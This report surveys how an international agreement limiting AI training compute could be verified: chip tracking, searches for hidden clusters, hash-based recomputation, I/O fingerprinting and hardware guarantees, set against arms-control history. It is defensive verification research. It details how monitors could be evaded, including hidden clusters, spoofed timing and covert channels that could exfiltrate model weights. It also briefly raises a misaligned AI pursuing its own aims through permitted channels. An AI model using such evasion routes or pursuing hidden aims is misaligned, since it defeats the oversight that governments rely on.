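A random return request requires the owner to deliver a particular chip to a nearby embassy or similar office, usually within 24 to 48 hours. Most owners couldn't retrieve a chip from another country in that time. The method suits export controls, but it would be less useful under an agreement between the United States and China, because China could move a registered chip to a secret site within its own borders and still deliver it on time.

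Location checks by signal delay have a similar weakness. A server at a known location sends the chip a message and times the answer. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a two-millisecond round trip means the chip is at most 200 kilometres away. Measurements from several servers narrow down its position. Researchers have built a basic version for the H100, and Avellar and Grunewald cite cost estimates of less than $1 million for the chip software and $2.5–12.5 million a year for the servers.

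Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimates that locating chips by network timing is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is usually enough to identify the country, but not to tell a declared data centre from a secret one nearby. Slow networks can make a chip appear farther away than it is, and a skilled adversary could manipulate the timing or take over one of the servers. A chip stored in a warehouse cannot respond, so a missing response is a reason to investigate, but the chip may also be in transit or under repair.

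The "high" ratings for return requests and signal delay thus apply mainly to smuggling across borders. To detect chips a government has moved within its own territory, inspectors would need to visit the declared site or search for the hidden site.

### Location tracking in law and on the market

In the United States, the Chip Security Act would require a way to detect when exported AI chips are illegally diverted. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. In early December, congressional leaders agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The bill before Congress on 9 December included language from the act (Hindustan Times, 2026, *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions*) but had not yet become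 law.

The committee's version gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. The department could choose location signals or settle for inspections or inventories. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the text requires only "periodic" inspections, which owners might predict. An owner who knew the date could move equipment before the inspectors arrived.

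Chip makers have sent mixed messages about whether tracking is feasible. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the act, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him that tracking was feasible. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm his account (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026).

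Nvidia introduced a tracking product, Fleet Intelligence, in 2025. On 30 November 2026 it announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool, but it has given no start date. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, according to Martin (2026), *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. That is about 0.5% of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's count, which also includes other companies' chips. Only Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips support the cryptographic identity check, but older chips such as the H100 could still be useful for a breakout.

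These measures would give the US government more information about where American chips go. They would give China no evidence about chips inside the United States, and they do not cover Huawei's chips. An agreement between the two countries would require location data that each could trust, perhaps from jointly run servers, and comparable identity checks for Chinese chips.

### Searching for undeclared clusters

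Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s, which the IAEA failed to detect while its inspectors concentrated on declared sites. The agency later began to consider everything it knew about a country's nuclear capabilities when planning inspections. Avellar and Grunewald argue that chip inspectors could also miss a lot if they concentrate on declared sites.

Satellite images can reveal large clusters by their cooling equipment. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts and fit in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres. Removing that much heat usually takes cooling towers or large water-cooled machines. Only 3% of American commercial buildings smaller than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so one on a 2,000-square-metre building looks unusual. But a cluster of 1,000 H100s can use air-cooled units like those on hospitals and supermarkets.

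One small test supports this limit. Joshua Clymer built a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. It found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Intelligence agencies with better images might find smaller clusters.

Electricity records can help inspectors find hidden data centres, which use power steadily day and night. Cryptocurrency mines, paper mills and smelters do the same, so the records can only suggest where to look. Inspectors need the electricity company's cooperation, and a government could keep a data centre out of the company's records by generating its own power. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts, which is within the output range of the nuclear reactors on some aircraft carriers.

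Koopmanschap and Barten rate how well these methods work for clusters of different sizes, measured in H100 equivalents.

| Method | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Works | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Aircraft and drones | Works | Works | Works partly | Fails |
| Electricity records | Works | Works partly | Works partly | Fails |
| Any of these, if the owner conceals the cluster | Works partly | Fails | Fails | Fails |

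The last row matters most for a breakout, since a government that planned one would try to conceal it. Concealment will become easier as chips improve. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that computing power per watt grows 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, after five years a cluster equivalent to 10,000 H100s would draw about one megawatt instead of ten and look much like an ordinary commercial building.

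Sensors near a suspected site can pick up vibration, noise or electromagnetic emissions, which may help detect underground facilities. They have to be close by, so they are better for confirming a suspicion than for searching a country. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers whether heat, sound or cameras could reveal clusters on the seabed. It is not yet clear that anyone could build an underwater site large enough to train the most advanced models.

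Inspectors can also look for evidence of construction and purchases. Data centres buy many specialised parts besides chips, so Baker and colleagues suggest asking the companies that supply them. They also propose checking building designs, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants, to make sure a declared data centre has no hidden rooms. News reports, social media posts and building permits may reveal other sites.

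Builders, suppliers and others may notice things that satellite images don't show. Scher and Thiergart rate human intelligence, including spies, whistleblowers and official interviews, as highly feasible within a year. This kind of intelligence doesn't depend on a cluster's power use or appearance, but smaller sites employ fewer people who could talk.

### How large a cluster could stay hidden, and for how long?

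Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors cannot rule out a hidden cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100 equivalents if a government actively conceals it, although they consider the upper end difficult to hide. Their rough ceiling is about a million chips, the number that might be unaccounted for worldwide, but those chips probably have many different owners. All these estimates are based on public information and are very uncertain because few researchers have studied deliberate concealment.

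At the speed assumed earlier, 100,000 hidden chips would perform 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days and 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven hours.

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate how large a hidden cluster could be, but not how long it could stay hidden. That may depend largely on how many people know about it. If, for example, each person had an independent 1% chance per year of revealing the project to someone who acts on the information, a project with 20 people would have an 82% chance of staying secret for a year, and one with 200 people would have a 13% chance.

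The real rate could be far lower in a country that watches its citizens closely and punishes leaks severely. The Soviet biological weapons programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, yet 17 years passed between the treaty and Pasechnik's defection. If each employee had had a 1% chance of exposing it each year, Western governments would have learned the details within weeks. Whistleblowers may therefore be a stronger safeguard in the United States than in China, and the two governments might disagree about how much other monitoring they need.

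The time available for a search also depends on the threshold. If the limit is 10²⁶ FLOP and 10,000 hidden chips need 290 days to reach it, inspectors have that long to find them during the training run. If the limit is 10²⁴ FLOP, the same chips reach it in three days, so inspectors would have to find the cluster before the run starts. Their best opportunity would be while the government is gathering chips and preparing the site. That took about four months for the fastest large AI data centre so far, but a government could move a few hundred chips into an existing building much faster.

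## How can the use of declared chips be checked?

Once inspectors know how many chips a government has, they still need to know what those chips are used for. Suppose government B has registered 100,000 chips, and government A wants to be sure that none of them were used in a banned training run. The simplest check would be to copy everything in B's data centres and read it, but the copy would include B's models, its training data and its customers' messages. B therefore has to show, without handing any of this over, that its chips were used only for permitted work.

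A needs evidence that B's account of its work is both true and complete. Even if B did everything it reported, it may also have done work it didn't report.

### Six approaches that can back each other up

Baker and colleagues drew on published research and 18 expert interviews to describe six approaches to checking compliance with an agreement. One approach uses security features inside AI chips. For example, secure boot lets a chip run only approved system software, and that software could keep a signed log of the chip's work.

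Two approaches use separate monitoring devices. Network taps copy the data that passes between chips, so that inspectors can compare it with the work the owner reported. Analog sensors measure physical quantities such as power use, which inspectors can use to estimate how much computing took place and check whether the reported work adds up to that total.

The remaining three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence agencies. They need little new technology, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

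Each approach could in principle check an agreement by itself, but any might fail. In the private-type example, A needed a 57% chance of catching a tempted B in time. Two approaches that each have a 35% chance would together reach 58%, because B would escape both only 0.65 × 0.65 = 42% of the time. This assumes the two approaches fail for unrelated reasons. If a single flaw could disable both, the chance might be no better than 35%.

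Baker and colleagues call the six approaches only "largely" independent. Taps and sensors both need physical protection against tampering, and both would probably send their data to a small cluster that the two governments had secured together. A weakness in that cluster could undermine both approaches. Adding approaches also raises the risk of false alarms. If three of them each had a 5% chance per year of wrongly accusing an honest government, the chance of at least one false accusation in a year would be about 14%.

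Security features inside the chips could give the most detailed evidence, because with the other approaches inspectors must infer from the outside what a chip did, but these features are also the hardest to trust. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module, and Intel counted 55 weaknesses disclosed in 2024 in its own and AMD's security technologies. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a flaw in a chip's circuits after selling it. China would also have to trust features that Nvidia designed, and the United States would have to trust Huawei's. Separate devices avoid some of these problems, because engineers can design them for security instead of speed and add them to existing chips.

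### How recomputation exposes a false record

Several proposals use hashes to let A test B's records without reading them. A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly construct another file with the same hash.

Suppose B says that its chips spent Tuesday answering customers' questions with an approved model. The check works as follows:

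1. A monitoring device divides the day's data into segments and calculates a hash of each.
2. A receives the hashes, and B keeps the data. This commits B to its record, because any altered version would have a different hash.
3. A then chooses some segments at random.
4. B puts the data for those segments into a sealed computing facility. Computers there confirm that the data match the hashes, and run the approved model again on the same questions.
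5. If the model gives the recorded answers, the facility reports a pass and reveals nothing else.

If B was really training a banned model on Tuesday and A selects a segment from that training, the true data would reveal it, invented conversations would not match the hash, and refusing would look suspicious.

Shavit (2023) made an early proposal of this kind in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Chinchilla was a language model that took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP to train.) In this design, each chip's built-in software copies the part of the model in its memory at random moments and stores a hash of this snapshot. The owner also keeps a training transcript, which includes the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors later examine a random selection of chips, look for signs of tampering, and ask the owner for the transcript that explains each snapshot. Repeating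 the whole training run would take as much computation as the original, so inspectors would need a reliable way to test a transcript by repeating only parts of the run.

Shavit also calculated how many chips inspectors would have to examine. Let q be the chance that a randomly chosen chip holds evidence of the banned run. To find at least one such chip with probability p, inspectors must examine

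s = ln(1 − p)/ln(1 − q)

chips. Suppose B has 100,000 H100s and spreads a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP over a year. At the speed Shavit assumes, the run occupies 314 chips, or 0.3% of the total. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, 95% of those 314 will have saved at least one in any given month. Inspectors who examined 771 chips over the year would then have a 90% chance of finding evidence. For the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, they would have to examine about 7,600. (These figures are for runs that continue to twice the limit, because a snapshot from before the limit proves nothing.)

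For a world stock of ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, Shavit estimated that 232 inspectors could catch training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP. Catching runs of 10²⁴ FLOP would take more than 2,000 inspectors. For comparison, the IAEA had 280 active inspectors in 2021.

Shavit presented the design as a set of problems to solve. Many existing chips lack the security features it needs. Chips used for other scientific work, such as climate modelling, would need an exemption until inspectors could reliably tell that work from AI training. Some later designs keep the hashes and random selection but move the recording to devices outside the chip.

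### How many checks are enough?

Suppose B's record for a month contains 100,000 segments, and inspectors check 1% of them at random. A banned run that fills 300 segments escapes only if they choose none of the 300. As with the sampling of registered chips, the chance of checking at least one is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ = 95%.

If the run filled only 30 segments, the chance would be 26%.

If A doesn't know how tempted B is to cheat, it can sample enough segments to deter either type. Deterring a restrained B takes a 32% chance of detecting a run of 300 segments, which requires about 130 checks a month. Deterring a tempted B takes a 57% chance, which requires about 280. A could afford the extra 150 checks because most of the expense is likely to be in building the recording system. But this only deters cheating on declared chips.

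For the 95% figure to hold, the record must also be complete. If it contained only 100 of the 300 banned segments, the chance of detection would fall to 63%, and if it contained none, the chance would be zero. B must commit to the record before A makes its selection, and must be unable to predict or influence that selection. A check must also recognise a banned segment when it examines one. If it did so only half the time, the overall chance would be 78%. Finally, the results must arrive within the response window.

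Honest segments must almost always pass, too. If each had a 0.1% chance of failing because of a technical fault, 1,000 checks a month would produce at least one failure in 63% of months without any cheating. If A thought there was a 20% chance that B was running a banned project of 300 segments, a failed check would raise that estimate only to 28%. If honest segments failed once in 100,000 checks, a failed check would raise it to 96%.

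Finally, random checks estimate the share of work that is false, but a treaty limits the absolute amount of computation. If 300 random checks all pass, A can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the month's work was false. At the speed assumed earlier for hidden chips, 1% of a month's work is about 10²⁴ FLOP on 100,000 chips and about 10²⁵ FLOP on a million. A therefore needs more checks to enforce the same limit as B's stock of chips grows.

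### Getting the same answer twice

Recomputation is conclusive only if an honest repeat produces exactly the same result. AI chips seem to make this difficult, because they round numbers as they add them, and the order of addition affects the rounding. For example, if a computer keeps three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010. If inspectors accept approximate matches to allow for such differences, a dishonest owner could blame rounding for a discrepancy.

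Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, tested how serious this problem is using unmodified versions of vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, two widely used programs for running language models. When Cankaya kept the chip type, software versions, number format and division of work between chips the same, repeated runs gave identical results down to the last bit, even on different physical chips.

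The only exceptions came from routines for some compressed models, in which the chip adds numbers in whatever order they arrive. Switching to another routine for the same model solved the problem. The number of requests that a chip processed together also affected the rounding, although their content did not, so an operator would have to log that number for each pass through the model. An earlier method avoided this dependence by changing the software, but it made the model about 20% slower.

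Cankaya also wrote a program that runs on ordinary processors and predicts exactly what four types of Nvidia chip would compute. Most tests covered single parts of Qwen 3 4B, a small language model, but the program also reproduced a complete pass through the model. China could in principle use such a program to check work done on American chips without trusting or owning those chips. Cankaya has not yet optimised the program for speed, and further tests are needed to show that it works for the largest models. The experiments cover only inference, whereas many proposed agreements mainly limit training.

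### Recording what enters and leaves a cluster

Exact recomputation can show that a record is true, but not that it is complete. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose recording all data that enters or leaves a cluster, to prevent its owner from secretly extracting the results of banned work.

Their gateway device sits between the cluster and the outside network. It calculates hashes of the traffic, replaces technical details that could carry hidden messages, and releases the data on a fixed schedule so that its timing carries no message. A receives only the hashes. Each hash has to cover enough text that A cannot identify the text by trying every likely message. Cankaya and colleagues suggest at least ten tokens (words or parts of words).

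Neither government has to trust the other's processors. An optical splitter, a simple piece of glass, gives B a copy of everything the device sends to A. B can then calculate the same hashes and confirm that the device is sending A nothing else. When the device needs random numbers, both governments contribute to them, so neither can control the result.

Cankaya and colleagues have only simulated the device in software, at about 39 megabits a second. A typical data-centre link carries 100 gigabits a second, roughly 2,500 times as much. They expect a hardware version to reach that speed, because engineers have already built the main components to run that fast. The device would delay traffic by roughly 10 to 100 milliseconds.

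They also estimate the cost of storage. A cluster of 100,000 chips might produce 200 million tokens a second. Storing a year of this output, with about 200 bytes of packaging per token, would take 1,260 petabytes. The disks would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centre. Most of the stored data would be packaging that B could reconstruct later, so the real cost could be much lower.

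The largest remaining gap comes from small variations in a model's answers. If inspectors accepted approximate matches, these variations could in the worst case carry hidden information out of a cluster of 200,000 chips at 40 megabits a second, enough to move a one-terabyte model in under three days. Exact recomputation would largely close this gap, so the fingerprinting design depends heavily on results like Cankaya's. The design also requires physical monitoring to ensure that the cluster has no other outside connection.

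Some valuable results are very short, so a record of outgoing traffic may not reveal the work behind them. Inspectors therefore also need to account for the chips' time. Recomputing a sample of the customer work could support a claim that 90% of B's capacity had gone to serving customers, by confirming the sampled work and measuring how much computing it required.

### Adding the checks to existing data centres

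Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) combines these methods in a system designed for existing chips. Governments should be able to install the system within weeks or months, for less than 10%, and ideally less than 1%, of the cost of the monitored hardware. Cankaya advises against trying to develop a complex chip that both governments trust. Nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades working on electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with very simple circuits.

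Network taps would send A hashes of the data, and B would keep the data itself on site. When A selected a segment, B would feed that segment's data into a sealed facility containing at least three small clusters. B would trust one cluster, A another, and a third party another. Each cluster would repeat the computation separately, and no result would leave the building unless the results from all the clusters matched.

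Each government could use fast commercial chips for this work without fully trusting them. A small, simple computer would give the fast chip the inputs but withhold the answer that B had recorded. A compromised chip could not then match that answer without doing the calculation.

If B did not produce the data, or the data did not match the hash, B would fail the check. If the computation gave a different answer, investigators would have to find out whether the record was false or something had malfunctioned.

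Instead of using the sealed facility, B could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a computation gave a certain result without exposing the data to any of A's devices. One existing system takes 803 seconds on a single A100 chip to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. According to calculations in the online version of Cankaya's paper, 100 chips from a fleet of 200,000 could complete about 11,000 proofs a day. If all of these succeeded, A could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the day's requests broke the rules. A model 100 times larger would need about ten times as much computing for each proof. These systems also cannot yet reproduce the exact rounding of AI chips.

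Readers of the online version raised several objections. One argued that exact recomputation would force companies to freeze or constantly retest all their software, which would make monitored chips slow and expensive to use and drive serious work elsewhere. Cankaya replied that inference software normally gives repeatable results already. The reader accepted this but maintained that training is much harder to repeat, partly because each step builds on the one before. Cankaya suggests starting with inference, and auditing finished models until a method for training is ready.

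This is a significant concession for an agreement that bans large training runs. Until inspectors can recompute training, they would have to rule out training indirectly, by showing that permitted inference had used up the chips' time. That could work in a data centre that only serves customers, but not in one where B trains permitted models.

Cankaya proposes AI inspectors to judge whether people are using an approved model for a forbidden purpose. These judgements are less exact than a comparison of hashes, and readers also feared that frequent false alarms would lead governments to ignore warnings. Cankaya recognises this danger and calls for tests to identify common errors, but does not specify how to investigate them.

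Another reader asked about a misaligned AI system that pursues its own aims through permitted channels. Random checks deter a government that fears exposure but may not deter such a system. Readers also pointed out that the design does not protect against data centres A does not know about. Cankaya agreed and treats chip tracking as a separate problem.

### Hardware that could block a banned run

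A government determined enough to accept the consequences of detection could still carry out a banned run under any of these systems. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes hardware that could also stop the run. Aarne and Petrie's calculation of when an agreement would be stable is based on this technology.

Each AI chip, or small group of chips, would share a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip called a guarantee processor. All data and instructions would pass through this processor, which could then sign statements about the work. For example, the processors in a cluster could jointly confirm that a training run had used less than 10²⁵ FLOP without revealing the exact figure. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and could permanently disable the AI chip. The design would be public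 so that both governments could examine it.

If governments used the processors only for reporting, B could still start a banned run, but it could not produce a valid statement that it had complied. Governments could also program the processors to enforce rules. A cluster might then need a licence from several governments to continue training beyond a threshold. The processors might also stop the chips unless the owner installed an approved update, perhaps every three months.

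If blocking kept B's declared chips from performing the banned run, B's hidden resolve to break out would matter less. New leaders with little resolve to keep the limits could not abandon them overnight, because they would first have to obtain chips without guarantee processors. That would take time and might alert A. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a country with its own chip factories could eventually leave the agreement this way.

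However, blocking could also weaken A's ability to respond to cheating. If A needed B's approval to unlock its chips, B could prevent A from restarting its AI development, so A's threat to restart would no longer deter B. The rules would have to let A unlock its chips after a violation by B, without giving either government an easy excuse to unlock its own.

The processor also cannot detect what people will do with a result. For instance, the same computation can find a software flaw whether the user wants to repair it or exploit it. And the system would not cover older chips unless governments replaced or modified them.

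Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but say strong physical security and sophisticated checks "could take several years". Early versions might combine existing security features with modified network cards, locks, seals and cameras. These would offer weaker protection, but could help governments find flaws before they relied on the technology.

### Which methods are ready?

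*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting the use of AI hardware and rates how close each is to deployment. Most of the methods especially useful for a treaty still need research. Physical inspection is the main exception, but inspectors cannot watch every chip all the time.

Some methods may prove less mature in a dispute between governments than they look. Software has identified AI training from power use, network traffic and similar data with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. But Ansari found no systematic test of its accuracy when an owner disguises the work. No one has published how often power monitoring misidentifies other computing as AI training.

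Ansari cites a 2024 estimate that mechanisms inside chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. Work that began in April 2026, when Ansari's review appeared, would therefore finish between late 2031 and early 2034. AI systems may now speed up the design work, but manufacturers would still have to produce millions of chips and owners would have to install them. An agreement signed before enough of these chips are in use would have to rely mainly on inspections, separate monitoring devices and people.

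The table uses Ansari's maturity ratings except for network taps and interviews, which Ansari did not rate. Those entries are based on work by Cankaya and colleagues and by Baker and colleagues. Ansari's rating for recomputation covers training and predates Cankaya and colleagues' tests of inference. The last two columns are judgements based on how each method works.

| Method | Maturity | Intrusiveness | Dependence on trusted hardware |
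|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Usable now | High: inspectors enter the site | Low |
| Staff interviews | Little new technology needed | High for the staff involved | None |
| Power monitoring | Usable now for rough detection | Low: mainly reveals power use | Low: meters must be genuine |
| Classifying work from activity data | Usable now with cooperative owners, near-term against cheating | Medium: reveals patterns of use | Medium: measurements must be genuine |
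| Network taps | Complete system designed but not built | Medium: only hashes leave the site | Medium: each side trusts its own devices |
| Recomputation of training | Needs research | High: models and data enter a sealed facility | Medium to high: depends on who controls the facility |
| Signed reports from chips | Near-term with commercial features, needs research to resist governments | Medium: chips report on their own work | High |
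| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees | Needs research | Medium for reporting, high if they can block work | High |

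## Does inspection reveal too much to be accepted?

A government that intends to comply may still refuse the inspections that would prove it, because inspectors could also discover secrets and weaknesses that help a rival. Political scientists call this the transparency-security trade-off. For example, an American inspector who checks a Chinese data centre for a forbidden training run might find out which military projects share the building, and a Chinese inspector in the United States could do the same.

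### Why no level of access may be acceptable

Coe and Vaynman argue that enough monitoring can replace trust, but that governments rarely agree to it because of the trade-off between transparency and security. In their model, state B can arm in secret, and state A can respond with anything from sanctions to war. B also decides whether to let A's monitors in. If it does, A is more likely to notice any arming, but may also do better in a conflict, for example by learning where B's forces are weak.

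Let t be B's openness, measured by the chance that A detects cheating. An agreement that relies on access needs a value of t that satisfies

t_min ≤ t ≤ t_max.

The lower limit, t_min, is the level of detection needed to deter B from cheating. Above the upper limit, t_max, A would gain more by using what it has learned against B than by keeping the agreement. If t_min is higher than t_max, any access that would reassure A would endanger B. This problem doesn't arise if A can reach t_min with its own satellites and spies, because B then doesn't have to let inspectors in.

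Gan's payoffs can illustrate this, although the added numbers are invented. Complying is worth 2.5 to A, and an open race is worth 1. Suppose that with every 10 percentage points of detection, A also learns enough about B to make a race worth 0.3 more to A. Racing and complying are then worth the same at 50% detection, so t_max is 50%. The table, which leaves out the cost of inspections, shows how the result changes if inspectors learn more or less.

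| A's gain in a race per 10 points of detection | Highest safe detection | Restrained B (needs 32%) | Tempted B (needs 57%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 75% | Can be deterred safely | Can be deterred safely |
| 0.3 | 50% | Can be deterred safely | Cannot |
| 0.5 | 30% | Cannot | Cannot |

In the middle row, A and a restrained B could agree on inspections if A knew that B was restrained. Since A doesn't know this, it would want at least 57%, which is more than B can safely allow. In the earlier private-type example, only cost kept A from demanding inspections strong enough for a tempted B. With the trade-off, A may be unable to demand them even if they are free.

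A could promise not to use what its inspectors learn, but B has no way to hold A to that promise. This is another commitment problem, this time on the part of the inspecting government. In Coe and Vaynman's full model, A can also offer B better terms to keep it in the agreement, but no terms are good enough once A's gain from exploiting its access and B's gain from expelling the inspectors and arming together exceed the value of the agreement. They show in an appendix that the main results still hold when both states can arm and both are open to inspection, as they would be under a compute agreement.

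How much inspectors learn depends largely on what else is at the site. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing nuclear material with a ban on turning that material into bombs. Countries produce the material in a few large plants but could make bombs on many military bases, so inspectors enforcing the second ban would see far more of a country's defences.

### Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War

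After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors searched Iraq for weapons of mass destruction. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors after that, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the Special Security Office, which had hidden the weapons programmes and also protected Saddam.

Iraq had good reason to fear the inspectors. The United States was trying to help Saddam's opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. In recordings captured after the 2003 invasion, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Coe and Vaynman conclude that if inspections had not posed this danger, Iraq would have accepted them in full and there would have been no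 war. Their conclusion is bold because it assumes that proof of disarmament would have satisfied the United States, which was already trying to remove Saddam.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or air forces. Spies and newspapers could follow a battleship's construction, which took years and usually happened in the open. Governments would have needed inspections to verify limits on aircraft, because a factory that built airliners could quickly switch to bombers. Britain opposed inspections because they would have revealed how few military supplies it had. The head of its navy ministry spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard", and British officials worried that France would stop believing in Britain's promise to defend it. The United States feared that Japan would learn too much about American defences in the Philippines.

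Coe and Vaynman say governments thought spies would notice any large violation of the naval limits and regarded small ones as unimportant. The signatories protected their secrets by accepting that some cheating would go unnoticed, which allowed Japan to secretly build oversized cruisers.

American and Soviet negotiators knew about the trade-off from the start of the Cold War. A CIA report of 1951 warned that more thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviet Union to hide weapons but would expose more American secrets. In the early 1980s, during talks on intermediate-range missiles, the United States proposed inspections of almost any missile site at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided they could not accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology and radar.

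The United States and the Soviet Union found a solution in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. One difficulty was that the banned SS-20 missile looked the same from the outside as the permitted SS-25, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). The United States proposed closely monitoring one missile factory, using a sensor that could detect banned missiles as they left without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Soviet leaders had also come to believe that inspections would embarrass their military more than weaken it.

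Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in these three cases account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries. The trade-off has therefore affected some of the most important attempts at arms control, but we cannot infer from three chosen cases how often it is the main obstacle. The INF Treaty shows that a government's fear of inspection can change, either because engineers find a less revealing method or because leaders reconsider what they have to lose.

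### What a refusal reveals

American analysts came to assume that Iraq deceived inspectors because it had weapons to hide, as The Foreign Service Journal (2010) recounts. They had some reason to, because Iraq had concealed most of its biological weapons programme for years, and inspectors discovered it only after Saddam's son-in-law defected. But analysts continued to interpret Iraq's refusals this way after its reasons for refusing had changed. According to the National Security Archive, a 2006 CIA review criticised them for not considering how events looked to "a paranoid dictatorship".

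A refusal is strong evidence of a plan to cheat only if honest governments rarely refuse. Suppose A thinks there is a 20% chance that B is tempted to cheat. A tempted B would refuse a certain inspection 90% of the time, and an honest B would refuse 60% of the time because it fears espionage. If B refuses, A's estimate should rise only to

(0.2 × 0.9)/(0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 27%.

If the inspection revealed so little that an honest B would refuse only 10% of the time, the estimate would rise to 69%. A can therefore learn more about B's intentions by asking for less intrusive access. A can also consider which sites B refuses to open. Fear of espionage would be a plausible explanation if B refused access only to the data centres that serve its intelligence agencies, but A would have more reason to worry if B kept inspectors out of an ordinary commercial site after A had offered to protect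 the site's secrets.

Coe and Vaynman argue that when the two states have no agreement, B's refusal of inspection has "nothing to do with concealing" its arming, because A already expects B to arm. B refuses only to protect its position in a conflict. This applies only partly to a government that has signed an agreement, since it may also have violations to hide.

### Are AI clusters more like missiles or biotechnology?

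In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) use two variables to identify which technologies cause the most severe trade-off between detecting cheating and protecting secrets. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, which depends on the technology's appearance, its production methods, where and how governments deploy it, and how fast they can convert it between uses. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors need more access when military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, and that access reveals more unrelated secrets when the technology is highly integrated.

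| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Few obstacles, as with long-range missiles since about 1970 | Inspections are risky but less necessary, as with warships |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Inspections are necessary but tolerable, as with nuclear technology | "Dead zone", as with drones and cyber weapons |

Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 military technologies and found that five had been in the dead zone. Governments failed to reach agreements on almost all of those five. The exception was biological weapons, but the Soviet Union easily violated the Biological Weapons Convention.

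A technology can also move into the dead zone. In the 1960s, American intelligence could easily tell scientific satellites from orbiting weapons, and the superpowers agreed not to station nuclear weapons in space. By the late 1970s, many military and civilian tasks depended on satellites, and a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. The superpowers then failed three times to ban anti-satellite weapons. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American space shuttle, and the United States could not prove that the shuttle was harmless.

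Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone too. Military AI will probably look like civilian AI, and inspectors would need to examine its inner workings to tell them apart. Governments would refuse because the same algorithms might be used in many other weapons and products. However, AI is not one of the 24 technologies they studied, and they excluded components such as microprocessors. Their prediction is also about military AI systems, whereas inspectors enforcing a compute limit could count chips without reading any code.

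*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* argues that nuclear inspectors can take physical measurements that any trained expert can check, but no comparable measurement shows whether an AI system will prove harmful. Chip counts and power readings can be checked in the same way, but they measure the size of a computation and are only weak evidence of how dangerous the result may be.

Daley places large AI clusters between missile silos and biotechnology. They are big, stay in one place and need a lot of supporting infrastructure, as silos do. But the same cluster can do both permitted and forbidden work, just as a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. One cluster may serve scientists, customers, intelligence agencies and the armed forces.

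Katzke and Futerman apply Vaynman and Volpe's variables and reach a more hopeful conclusion. They agree that controls on AI in general would probably fail. But they think a project to build superintelligence would differ from most civilian AI because it would need the largest data centres, and that the economy would not yet depend on a system nobody had built. Governments could reduce the remaining risk by keeping military AI out of the data centres used for the largest training runs. Katzke and Futerman add that governments would tolerate a good deal of exposure because the benefits of an agreement are so large. A government that privately doubts the danger would tolerate less exposure.

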